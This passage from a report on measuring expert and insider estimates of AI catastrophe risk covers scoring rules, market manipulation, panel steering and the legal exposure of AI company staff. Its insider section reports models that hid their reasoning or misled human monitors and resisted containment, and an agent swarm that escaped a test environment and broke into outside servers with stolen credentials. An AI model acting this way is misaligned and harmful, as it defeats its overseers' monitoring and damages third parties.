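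payment = b × [r × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))]

Here q₀ is the forecast before a participant changes it, q is the forecast after the change, r is the final forecast, and b sets the size of the payments. Suppose b is $1,000, the forecast stood at 5%, and the market later closes at 10%. Someone who moved the forecast to 8% earns $18, while someone who moved it to 20% loses $16.

The last k participants get a flat fee instead. Without the flat fee, someone who forecast just before the end could profit by exaggerating. The final participant would see the exaggerated forecast and might be swayed by it, and two confident forecasts that agree pay more than two uncertain ones. If at least k more people follow, each with their own evidence, any single forecast has little influence on the last one.

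The random draw keeps people from knowing whether they are near the end. To have about 40 people on scored pay and ten on the flat fee, the organiser sets α at 1 / (40 + 10), or 2%. For each person who arrives, the chance that at least ten more will follow is then 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. Nobody earns anything if everyone repeats the opening forecast, whereas peer prediction rewards this laziness. But the proof assumes that participants start with the same beliefs, reason perfectly and hold independent evidence.

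Srinivasan and colleagues leave testing their design to future work. Lehmann describes two experiments on simpler self-resolving markets, which also settle on their own prices. In one, people guessed the share of black balls in an urn, and the self-resolving market was as accurate as an ordinary one. But few of its participants passed the comprehension check, so they may not have noticed any difference between the two markets. The other had only 78 participants, and its self-resolving markets did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

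### Paying AI insiders for agreement

Insiders at one company share training, briefings and often a financial stake, so they are likely to make the same errors. If a reassuring internal memo has convinced everyone that the risk of an escape is 2%, reciprocal scoring and peer prediction reward them for repeating that figure. The truth serum pays them nothing, whether the figure is right or wrong, because a unanimous answer that everyone predicted scores zero. In a self-resolving market, ten more participants who have read the same memo add almost no new evidence, so they can't correct a mistake. The organiser could use outsiders as the reference group, but insiders would then earn most by guessing what people without inside information believe.

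Staff can also coordinate easily, since they talk every day. If a truth serum scored only the answers, 100 colleagues could all answer no and predict a 50–50 split. Each would score ln(1 / 0.5), or 0.69, which is more than either side scored by being honest in the example. Scoring the predictions as well cancels that gain exactly, so an organiser should score both. Lehmann concludes that no method of this kind can fully prevent collusion.

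These methods may reward honesty least in the person an organiser most wants to hear from. Suppose one employee has seen an unreported escape attempt and estimates 20% on the running question, while everyone else estimates about 4%. Reciprocal scoring pays the employee most for answering 4%. In Karger and colleagues' model, people also care about being right, so they report a weighted average of their own belief and the answer they expect from others. With equal weights, the employee reports 12%. If the organiser triples the weight on the prize, the employee reports 8%, so a bigger prize hides more of what the employee knows.

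Karger and colleagues propose large teams that share information freely. If each member of a 50-person team has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. This works for facts like those in an obscure foreign-language article, but not for a company secret. If each outsider has perhaps a 0.1% chance of learning the secret, all 50 would miss it 95% of the time.

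The truth serum can reward people who give a minority answer, but rarely someone who is alone in giving it. Suppose an employee with secret information is the only one of 100 to answer yes to a question about an incident. The employee predicts that 5% will say yes, while the others predict 2%. "Yes" then scores −0.70 and "no" scores about 0.01. A self-resolving market could pay the employee well if later participants believed the forecast. With the market's liquidity parameter, b, set at $1,000, an employee who moves the forecast from 4% to 20% earns $176 if the market closes at 20%, but loses $93 if others move it back to 5%. They probably would, because the employee can't explain the forecast without revealing the secret.

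For insiders, a flat fee is the better choice. Where a record of the truth exists, the organiser can also check some answers against it at random, because, as Lehmann notes, a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when there is only some chance of a check. An auditor could open the incident log of one company in 20, chosen at random after everyone has answered, and pay its staff by their Brier scores, with prizes 20 times as large to offset the odds. This works for insider facts but not for forecasts of extinction.

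### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel shows how asking experts to predict each other's answers can mislead readers even when nobody lies. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would pick slow, moderate or rapid AI progress as the best match at the end of 2030. The institute can grade these predictions by polling the panel again. But when it published the results in November 2025, it presented the average expert's answers, 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid, as the chances of the scenarios, when they were predicted shares of the panel.

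The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* objects to the panel's figures, comparing them to a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, which doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

Suppose one expert is certain that progress will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Both could answer 23%, even though the first expert thinks there is almost no chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice.

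An expert's best answer also depends on how the institute scores it, though few panellists would work out how. The critic imagined asking what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. An expert who gives an eruption a 51% chance should answer 51% if the penalty is the squared error, but 100% if it is the absolute error.

One of the report's authors replied that asking about the panel's later choice allowed the institute to reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer, and cited the research on reciprocal scoring. A commenter on the blogger titotal's post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* added that asking about other people can make respondents more honest. This defence is weak here because few experts have a reason to lie about the speed of AI progress, though it would be stronger for a question about an employer's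 safety record.

By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed its report to give the figures as the share of panellists that the average expert expected to choose each scenario. The correction was right, but it left readers without the simple probability they wanted. The institute could have asked experts for the probability that more panellists will choose rapid progress than either alternative. It could then score the answers in 2030 with the Brier score, although it would still be scoring forecasts of the panel's opinion.

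## Limiting deliberate distortion in surveys, markets and panels

Rewards for honesty, such as a $50 payment or a good Brier score, won't influence people who would gain more from moving the published number. An AI company about to sell shares and its shareholders probably want a low estimate of catastrophic risk, unless they think fear makes the company's products look powerful. Campaigners for regulation want a high number, and their opponents want a low one. A government may want a low number while it races a rival and a high one when it asks for new powers. Traders want the price to move in whichever direction makes them money.

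An organiser usually can't tell who has these motives, so it's safer to use procedures in which a few dishonest people can't change much.

### Organised respondents

Suppose 100 honest survey respondents give a catastrophe an average chance of 5%, and ten members of a campaign group all answer 100%. The mean rises to (100 × 5 + 10 × 100) / 110, or about 13.6%. The median moves up by only five places, from between the 50th and 51st honest answers to between the 55th and 56th. It may not move at all, because so many people answer exactly 5%. Exaggerating doesn't help the campaigners, because ten answers of 50% would shift the median as far as ten answers of 100%.

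The median offers less protection when opinion is divided. If 50 honest respondents say 2% and 50 say 8%, the median is 5%, and ten more answers of 8% or higher would raise it to 8%. If there are 100 honest respondents, 50 organised high answers would move the median to the 75th percentile of the honest answers, and a campaign of more than 100 people could choose the median itself.

Trimming means dropping a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers before taking the mean. Dropping eleven of the 110 answers from each end removes all ten campaigners. Dropping only five from each end leaves five campaigners in and gives a mean of about 10%. The organiser therefore has to guess how many people will lie. Trimming also discards sincere extreme answers, which may come from the people with the most alarming evidence. Publishing the mean, the median and the full spread is better. A large gap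 between mean and median does not prove there was a campaign, since AI Impacts found a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% in a survey that nobody has shown to be rigged.

With a closed list, only people the organiser invited can answer, each through a personal link that works once, but this can't stop a campaign among the people invited. In the earlier example, 1,200 of 3,000 replies (40%) came from researchers who put the risk at 10% or more. If a campaign group persuades another 600 such researchers to reply, the share becomes 1,800 of 3,600, or 50%, although nobody lied or answered twice. To limit or detect such a campaign, the organiser can keep the survey open for only a short time, ask respondents whether anyone else urged them to reply, and compare early answers with late ones.

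To catch duplicate responses, the organiser can first check the contact list for researchers who may appear under two email addresses. After the survey closes, the organiser can look for repeated payment details and long written answers that match almost word for word. A shared IP address is weak evidence because colleagues in one office often have the same one, and storing IP addresses could expose insiders.

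In a prediction poll, weighting by past accuracy stops newcomers from moving the result, but it gives a dishonest forecaster with a good record more influence. In the earlier example, the weighted average of five forecasters' log-odds gave 6.8%, and forecaster D had 37% of the weight. If D entered 60% instead of an honest 10%, the result would be 16%. D would expect their Brier score on that question to worsen by 0.25, which adds only 0.0025 to their average over 100 questions. Recruiting more forecasters and capping each person's weight limits how far one person can move the result.

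### What it costs to move a price

On an automated market with the liquidity parameter b set at 1,000, a manipulator who pushes the running question from 5% to 15% pays

1,000 × ln(0.95 / 0.85) = $111

and receives 1,210 yes contracts. If the true probability is 5%, those contracts are worth about $60 on average, so the push really costs about $51. Raising b to 100,000 would raise that to about $5,000, but the sponsor could then lose almost $300,000 if the event happened.

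Someone who believes the 5% can expect to earn the same $51 by pushing the price back, but must tie up $1,099 until June 2030 to do so. Bonds would earn more over that period, as with other distant contracts, so the false price would probably remain. If the question settled in three months, bonds would earn only about $13 on the same money, and correcting the price would be more profitable.

Much of the earlier research on manipulation was reassuring, but it assumed or studied markets where traders can profit by correcting prices. In *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue that a manipulator gives informed traders someone to profit from, which encourages more people to become informed. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) summarises a 2006 laboratory experiment by Hanson, Oprea and David Porter, in which the other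 traders expected manipulators' biased orders and discounted them, so prices stayed accurate. Porter later co-wrote *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011), which reports laboratory evidence for the opposite view.

Real markets have also produced conflicting evidence. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied three:

- In October 2004, one trader on the TradeSports exchange drove the price of George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in three minutes. It recovered in less than an hour.
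- In New York's election betting between 1880 and 1944, newspapers reported charges of manipulation on about 2% of the days with quoted odds. Prices usually returned to near their earlier level within days, though more slowly when state and city races were included.
- In 2000, one of the two researchers made 11 planned trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets, choosing the side at random. The trades came to $3,116, about 2% of all trading. Prices typically went back within a few hours.

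Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger test on the play-money site Manifold. They randomly assigned 817 markets, many of them about AI, to a trade that raised the price by five points, a trade that lowered it by five points, or no trade. The ten-point gap between the raised and lowered markets had shrunk to about 7.5 points after a week and 6.9 after a month. After 60 days it was 5.9 points in the markets that had not yet resolved, so other traders had undone only 41% of the change. A follow-up on 110 Manifold markets whose currency was redeemable for dollars had broadly similar results over six days, at an average cost of $15.72 per trade.

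These results are compatible. The 2004 attack was a huge move in a closely watched market, and traders had no reason to believe it. Rasooly and Rozzi made small, plausible moves in markets with an average of 27 traders. AI danger contracts look more like those markets, and they probably recover less from manipulation, because the experiment excluded longer-term questions that resolved after 2025. If traders undid 41% of a push from 5% to 15%, the price would still be about 11% two months later, although a jump that large might look more suspicious.

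Markets with more traders recovered faster, undoing 33% of the push in a week compared with 17% in markets with fewer traders. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus undid 47%, compared with 23% in those whose question did not, though this difference was only marginally significant. The likely reason is that traders with another estimate to consult rely less on the price, so the organiser of a market on AI risk should publish a survey or poll on the same question next to it.

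A manipulator may only need a false price to last until a journalist quotes it. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) estimates that the median amount of money accompanying a five-point move on Polymarket was $21,773 overall and $8,144 for technology contracts. News articles cited only 1.4% of the markets with sudden moves within a week of the move, and prominent markets were both more expensive to move and more likely to be cited. Dividing the cost of a move by the citation rate gives $0.7–1.0 million per move that reaches the news, for both obscure and prominent markets.

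That figure is too high for a manipulator who knows how to attract attention. Ibrahim and Zaki point out that the trader can resell the contracts and recover most of the money. The October 2004 attack used $20,000 and got widespread coverage, while a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* would have cost $200,000. Quoting an average price over a month reduces the effect of brief attacks. Three days at 15% in a month otherwise at 5% would give an average of 6%.

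### Traders who control the outcome

Some traders can change the event they are betting on. In October 2025, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, ended an earnings call by reading out a list of words on which traders had bet $84,000 (Bloomberg, *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability*, 2025). In April 2026, France's weather service complained to police about possible tampering with a Paris temperature sensor whose readings were used to settle bets. Forum users suggested that someone had held a lighter or a hairdryer to it, but investigators had not yet established what happened (NPR, 2026).

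An employee who controls a release date has the same power. Suppose a market with b at 1,000 gives a 20% chance that an AI company will release its next model by 31 March. The employee buys "yes" contracts, then brings the release forward by cutting safety tests short. The most anyone can make this way is b × ln(1 / starting price), or 1,000 × ln 5 = $1,609. An employee who bought "no" contracts could profit by delaying the release.

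In the internal company market described earlier, where b was 200, someone on the team that stops misbehaving models could earn up to $461 by being slow to stop one. That is little compared with a salary, so a small b is a safeguard. On a large public exchange, the only limit on such earnings is how much other traders will stake.

Exchanges have begun to enforce bans on trading by people who know or can control the outcome. In February 2026 Kalshi announced two cases against traders who allegedly did one or the other, according to JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance*. Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* describes a US regulator's advice that exchanges should consider whether contracts are easier to manipulate when one person or a small group decides the outcome. But a ban also excludes people with useful knowledge.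 *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) gives the example of a congressional staffer, who may know more than the public about a vote and can also influence it. An AI company's release team is in the same position, so it is better to ask them in a confidential survey, where they have no bet to win.

The organiser can also make the outcome harder to manipulate. Dai and colleagues studied Polymarket contracts on whether Bitcoin's price would rise over five minutes, which settled on the price at a single moment. After the contracts launched, net trading on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds before settlement, and part of the price change then reversed. In the suspicious cases, a side with a 90–100% chance of winning lost 34% of the time when late trading pushed the price against it, compared with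 1% normally.

In August 2026 Polymarket began settling markets on an average price, soon taken over the last 60 seconds, and late attempts to push the price stopped deciding outcomes. The 921 accounts that Dai and colleagues had identified as manipulators made $7.4 million in suspicious cases in the 79 days before the switch and $8,000 in the 79 days after. That comparison exaggerates the effect because the researchers picked accounts that had profited, but the finding that late pushes stopped deciding outcomes doesn't depend on it.

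Contracts on which company has the best AI model have a similar weakness if they settle on one day's ranking by users' votes, because traders can vote too. An average over several weeks would be harder to manipulate. The running question has a different weakness, because a developer may be able to make it resolve "no" by hiding an escape.

### Steering a panel

A Delphi facilitator has more influence over the result than any respondent has over a survey. In the 2023 project on AI disagreements, the sceptics' initial median was 0.1% and the concerned participants' was 25%. If everyone in each camp gave its median, the median of a panel with six sceptics and five concerned members would be 0.1%. Replacing one sceptic with a concerned member would raise it 250-fold, to 25%, and neither anonymity nor the use of a median prevents this. The organiser should choose members by a published rule or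 a lottery, and report each camp's answers separately.

The facilitator's wording also affects the result, as the survey results on extinction showed, and so does the summary shown between rounds. For example, if five panellists start at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%, and each moves halfway towards the figure they see, the final median is 5% when they see the median (5%) but 8.3% when they see the mean (11.6%). A facilitator could therefore shift the result without reporting a false figure.

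The organiser of a panel could also distort its judgments by choosing which arguments to pass on. Panellists should be able to read every anonymous comment in full, and one member from each end of the range of judgments should approve the summary before it goes out. If an AI model writes the summary, the organiser should publish the instructions it received.

Members can also steer a panel. Even when comments are anonymous, colleagues in a small field may recognise a famous member's favourite arguments. A persuasive member can post more and longer comments than anyone else unless the organiser sets a word limit. An insider who writes "you would agree if you had seen what I have seen" poses a harder problem, because the others can't check the claim. The organiser can ask everyone for two estimates, one that gives weight to the claim and one that ignores it, and publish both.

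Publishing a panel's membership early gives lobbyists and employers a list of people to approach. This is another reason to name members only after the final round, and only with their consent. For members who don't consent, a count by type of employer is enough.

### What to fix and publish

**Registering the analysis beforehand** stops the organiser from choosing a method by its result. In an earlier example, the same five forecasts and extremising factor gave 1.9% or 16.5%, depending on the starting point. The registered plan should fix the wording, the rule for invitations, the closing date, the summary figure and the grounds for excluding answers. It should also allow for mistakes. Rasooly and Rozzi found that some of the 849 markets they had bet on broke the study's rules. They dropped those markets, reported that doing so didn't affect the main results, and listed every departure from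 their plan.

**Releasing anonymised data** lets critics recalculate the result with other methods. The organiser should leave out job titles and other identifying details, or give the full file only to an auditor.

**Declarations of interest** should cover employment, shares, funding, campaigning and any bets on the question itself. The organiser can then publish separate medians for people with and without a stake. If shareholders say 3% and everyone else says 8%, readers can decide how much weight to give each group. The organiser and its funders should make the same declaration.

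**Running parallel panels** helps check whether a facilitator is steering the results. The organiser randomly assigns members to panels with different facilitators, who don't see each other's summaries. A gap between two panels doesn't prove steering, because groups can differ widely without it. In the malware study by Murray and colleagues, the two groups' averages differed by 16.6 points with no sign of manipulation. With four or more panels, the organiser can see whether one stands out from the ordinary spread.

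### Signs of tampering

| Sign | Possible innocent cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A burst of survey replies, mostly at one end of the scale | A reminder email or a news story | Whether a group publicly urged people to take part |
| Long written answers that share phrases | Colleagues who read the same report | Whether the median changes if only one of them counts |
| A price that jumps on heavy trading without any news, then falls back | A trader who made a mistake | How many accounts traded, and whether a parallel poll also moved |
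| Unusual bets or readings just before settlement | Traders closing their positions | A second source for the same fact |
| Panellists who adopt the facilitator's figure without citing an argument | Reasonable trust in the group | Whether panellists who saw only the reasons moved as far |
| Dropouts mainly from one side | Workload | The medians of those who answered every round |

Unusually high trading volume is often the easiest sign of manipulation to see. In the 2004 attacks, volume was about a hundred times normal. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the bets on each of the disputed Paris temperatures were more than double the usual amount. But volume doesn't reveal a trader's motive. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) cites a French trader's $45 million bet on Donald Trump in 2024, which temporarily raised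 Trump's odds. A trader who sincerely expected Trump to win could have raised them just as much.

When answers show signs of deliberate distortion, the organiser should publish the result with and without them, following a rule set in the registered plan. Vague public warnings can also do harm. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports an experiment in which suspicion of manipulation made people trust the market less and choose worse policies, even when nobody had manipulated it. Someone who wants the public to ignore an estimate of AI risk may therefore only need to make people suspect that it was manipulated.

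## What staff of AI companies risk by answering

Most insiders don't want to distort estimates of AI risk, but they could lose their jobs for answering honestly. How much an employer would mind depends on whether the answer contains an opinion, a forecast or confidential information.

### What insiders know

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones. They also said that the newest models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or gave human monitors a misleading version of it.

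Insiders may also know about accidents and near misses. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. Before then, an employee who knew about the incident could have forecast the risk of another escape better than outsiders could.

Working at an AI company doesn't guarantee such knowledge. Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher at OpenAI until 2024, found the company becoming more siloed before she left, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. AI companies also employ recruiters and sales staff, who may know little more about dangerous models than people who follow the news. An organiser should therefore ask insiders what kind of work they do, in categories broad enough not to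 identify them.

### An opinion, a forecast and a secret

Confidentiality agreements cover information, so they don't normally stop an employee from saying that AI might kill everyone, if that opinion rests on public evidence and general experience. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind both put the chance of this at 10% or more, under their own names, while working for those companies. Company policy may still restrict who speaks to the press or on the company's behalf, so some employees add that they speak only for themselves.

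US law gives employees limited protection for their opinions. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers, and most American employees work "at will", which means they can be dismissed for any reason the law doesn't forbid. California is more protective. Its Labor Code bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities, and the state's supreme court has read "political activities" to include espousing a cause. That probably covers signing a public statement about AI policy, but it is less certain to cover answering a private questionnaire.

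**A forecast that draws on confidential information** is harder to classify. Confidentiality agreements commonly forbid staff to use such information outside their work, as well as to disclose it. An employee who answers "20%" because of an unpublished test result has arguably used that result, and may also have revealed something about it.

Suppose outsiders think there is a 5% chance that a company had a serious escape attempt last quarter. Employees who know of one answer 20% or more on the running question 60% of the time, and other employees do so 5% of the time. If outsiders learn that one employee answered 20%, the chance that there was an attempt rises to

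0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 39%

If two employees gave that answer independently, it rises to 88%. An employer could reasonably object to publishing those two numbers, even though neither employee described anything.

Paying staff for accurate forecasts increases their risk. OpenAI forbids employees to use its confidential information for personal gain, and a prize for the best forecast looks much like a winning bet. This is another reason to pay insiders a flat fee, which an organiser could offer to donate to charity instead.

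**Disclosing a secret** means reporting the fact itself. Confidentiality agreements forbid it, and trade-secret law may let the employer sue. The law makes exceptions, mostly for reports to officials. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, for example, an employee can give a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law.

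One companion indicator to the running question is whether staff needed more than an hour to stop a model that was acting against instructions. Answering "yes" discloses an incident, so this question exposes respondents to more legal risk than one about the chance of a catastrophe.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI has dismissed staff over both trading and contact with outsiders. The trading case became public in February 2026, when Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee after investigating their activity on Polymarket and other prediction markets (excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*). Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's CEO of Applications, told staff that the employee had used confidential company information. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades.

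In the other case, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026, and a week later the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups disputing the company's reasons. On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed them for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press).

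OpenAI told Korbak it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR, the independent evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company gave him no more details. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

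Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what information it accuses the three of mishandling. If OpenAI's account is correct, staff who share nothing confidential may have little to fear, but if the researchers are right, even contact the company had arranged can end in dismissal. An employee invited to a survey can't be sure which account is true, and an email from an unknown academic has much less official backing than METR had. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes the letter's claim that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak".

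### Why markets need the trades that employers forbid

Market prices become accurate when people with better information trade on it. Prediction platforms have used this as a selling point. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that Polymarket and Kalshi courted people with inside information and described their bets as a "signal". Employers, however, see such bets as misuse of confidential information.

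Insiders appear to trade on AI companies' plans. The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket accounts as suspicious, going back to March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome. Two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, another new account bet that he would return, made more than $16,000 and never traded again.

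This evidence suggests insider trading but doesn't prove it. Polymarket's public ledger shows account addresses without names, so the 13 accounts could belong to one person. Some new accounts win large bets by luck, and Unusual Whales did not identify any of the traders as OpenAI staff. The suspicious bets were on product launches and Altman's job, so even if insiders placed all of them, they don't show that insiders would make prices on AI dangers more accurate.

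The rewards for trading on knowledge of dangers may also be too small. In the earlier example of an automated market on the running question, someone who knew the answer was yes could make at most $2,996. Few employees would risk a job at an AI company for that. A larger subsidy would attract more employees, but the organiser would then be paying people to break their contracts.

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates event contracts, relies mainly on its anti-fraud Rule 180.1 to police insider trading on prediction markets. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that trading on valuable information the public lacks is usually legal. It breaks the law when the information is confidential and the trader, by deception, violates a duty owed to whoever supplied it. An AI company's employee who secretly bets on an unpublished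 test result probably meets that description, but a virologist who bets based on their own expertise does not.

An employer could presumably give staff permission to trade, which would remove the breach of duty. But exchanges set their own rules, and some forbid more than the law does. In February 2026 Kalshi fined a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast $20,000 for insider trading (Roberts, 2026, *Kalshi cofounder levels off-color remark at MrBeast employee caught for insider trading*). The editor had traded about $4,000 with "near-perfect" success. MrBeast's company then fired the editor, according to a March report (Pollard, 2026, *MrBeast fired video editor after the predictions market Kalshi accused the employee*).

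Trading in secret is also becoming harder on US exchanges. A CFTC rule will require them to collect data on traders' identities, and the new reporting system starts on 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). This will help investigators catch manipulators, but it will also discourage honest insiders whose trades might have corrected a false price.

On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved another rule, which governs the subjects contracts can cover. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) describes a two-step test that replaces the automatic ban the agency had proposed in 2024. The agency first asks whether a contract's settlement depends on war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or unlawful conduct, and if it does, decides whether the contract is against the public interest. The rule takes effect 60 days after official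 publication. A contract on the running question might need such a review, because an escaped AI system that breaks into a payment network could count as unlawful conduct. Approval would allow the contract but would not let insiders trade on their employers' secrets.

### What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws protect people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger to certain recipients. The table compares the main rules and promises that apply to staff of AI companies.

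| Rule or promise | Who can rely on it | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 87, from 2 August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Reports of breaches of the Act to the company or an authority, and to the public in limited cases |
| California's SB 53, from 1 January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Reports of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or of a breach of SB 53, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company |
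| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US Senate bill of May 2025 | Nobody until it becomes law | Reports of AI security flaws, breaches of federal law or substantial dangers to the public, made to federal officials, Congress or the company |
| OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, October 2024 | OpenAI staff | Reports made inside the company or to government agencies |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, October 2024 version | Anthropic's staff, former staff and job candidates | Raising safety concerns in public, which Anthropic promises not to prevent through non-disparagement clauses |

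The EU protects the widest range of people. Article 87 of its AI Act applies the 2019 whistleblowing directive, which protects people who go public if, for example, an authority has failed to act on their report in time or the public is in imminent danger. The European Commission's AI Office also runs an online tool for anonymous reports. Someone in San Francisco can use the tool, but would probably find it hard to enforce European employment protections against an American employer.

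The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 is close to the running question. It covers a model that evades its developer's control and contributes, in one incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. But the law's special whistleblower protections leave out contractors and most employees. A software engineer who hears at lunch about an escape attempt would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking to government agencies and to certain people at the company. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

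Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company listed its shares. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. It could protect an employee who reported that the company had told investors its models were under control while its own tests showed the opposite.

None of these laws and policies clearly protects an answer to an ordinary survey. Giving a probability is not reporting a breach of the law, and even an answer that described a real danger would usually have gone to the wrong recipient, because academics and think tanks are not authorities. Anthropic's promise comes closest, because it covers concerns raised in public, but it is about non-disparagement clauses and does not release anyone from confidentiality.

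Staff could be better protected if a government agency ran the survey. If a federal agency asked about serious incidents, a safety employee in California who described one would have a plausible claim to protection under SB 53, which covers disclosures to federal authorities. The protection would still depend on what the answer disclosed, and a bare probability estimate such as "15%" would probably not be enough. Staff might also trust a government less than a university with their identities.

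Organisers should tell insiders before they answer that whistleblower law probably won't protect them. They should also keep questions about incidents out of general surveys. An auditor who has the company's permission can collect those facts with much less risk to staff.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

Despite these risks, many insiders spoke up in 2026. The largest group signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. A copy of the list saved that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 the next day, and the programmer Willison later gave 1,324.

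Signing the statement was unusually safe, because Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it and the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, or 24%, withheld their names from the public. Some may value privacy, and some may have signed before the endorsements. But if about a quarter of signatories preferred anonymity when their own bosses supported the statement, more would probably want it for an answer that embarrassed their employer.

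Turnout varied widely between companies. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes estimates that divide the signatures by the number of staff on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, mainly DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares don't measure how many people agree, because the statement gave no way to record disagreement. The other 96% include people who disagreed, had never heard of it or were afraid to sign. The LinkedIn totals are rough and include staff who don't work on AI research. The blogger also notes that xAI was conspicuously missing. An organiser who pooled insiders' answers without regard to employer would mostly report the views of Anthropic and OpenAI staff.

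The signatures don't show how much danger people saw either. Seventy signatories added public comments, and their views varied widely. An OpenAI researcher described a deadly race, an Anthropic employee did not think the pace of progress was dangerous yet, and a Google scientist warned that slowing AI down could do more harm than good if handled badly. The wording allowed all of them to sign. The blogger thinks it was deliberately vague about the size of the threat and that a more explicit statement would have attracted fewer names. A probability question can't be vague in this way, so the response to the statement probably overstates how many insiders would answer one.

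The video project frominside.ai drew more explicit statements, from far fewer people. Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, recorded current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and released the testimony in late September. Nanda gave the estimate of at least 10% there, and an OpenAI engineer said that AI might cure cancer, take every job or kill everyone. Because the speakers are named, viewers can judge their expertise and hold them to their words. But people who think the danger is exaggerated, or who have secrets to protect, are less likely to take part. The testimony therefore shows that some well-informed people are sincerely worried, but not what share of their colleagues are.

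The sources who spoke to Mills in November went further and described internal models and tests. Anonymity apparently made this possible, but it also prevents readers from checking how senior the sources are or how many work at each company. Even if all two dozen were current employees, they would be about 0.15% of the 16,000 people LinkedIn lists at Anthropic and OpenAI. Their claim that many employees think the models can't be safely released is an impression of colleagues' views, not a count. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Neither company denied that staff are worried in the replies Mills reports.

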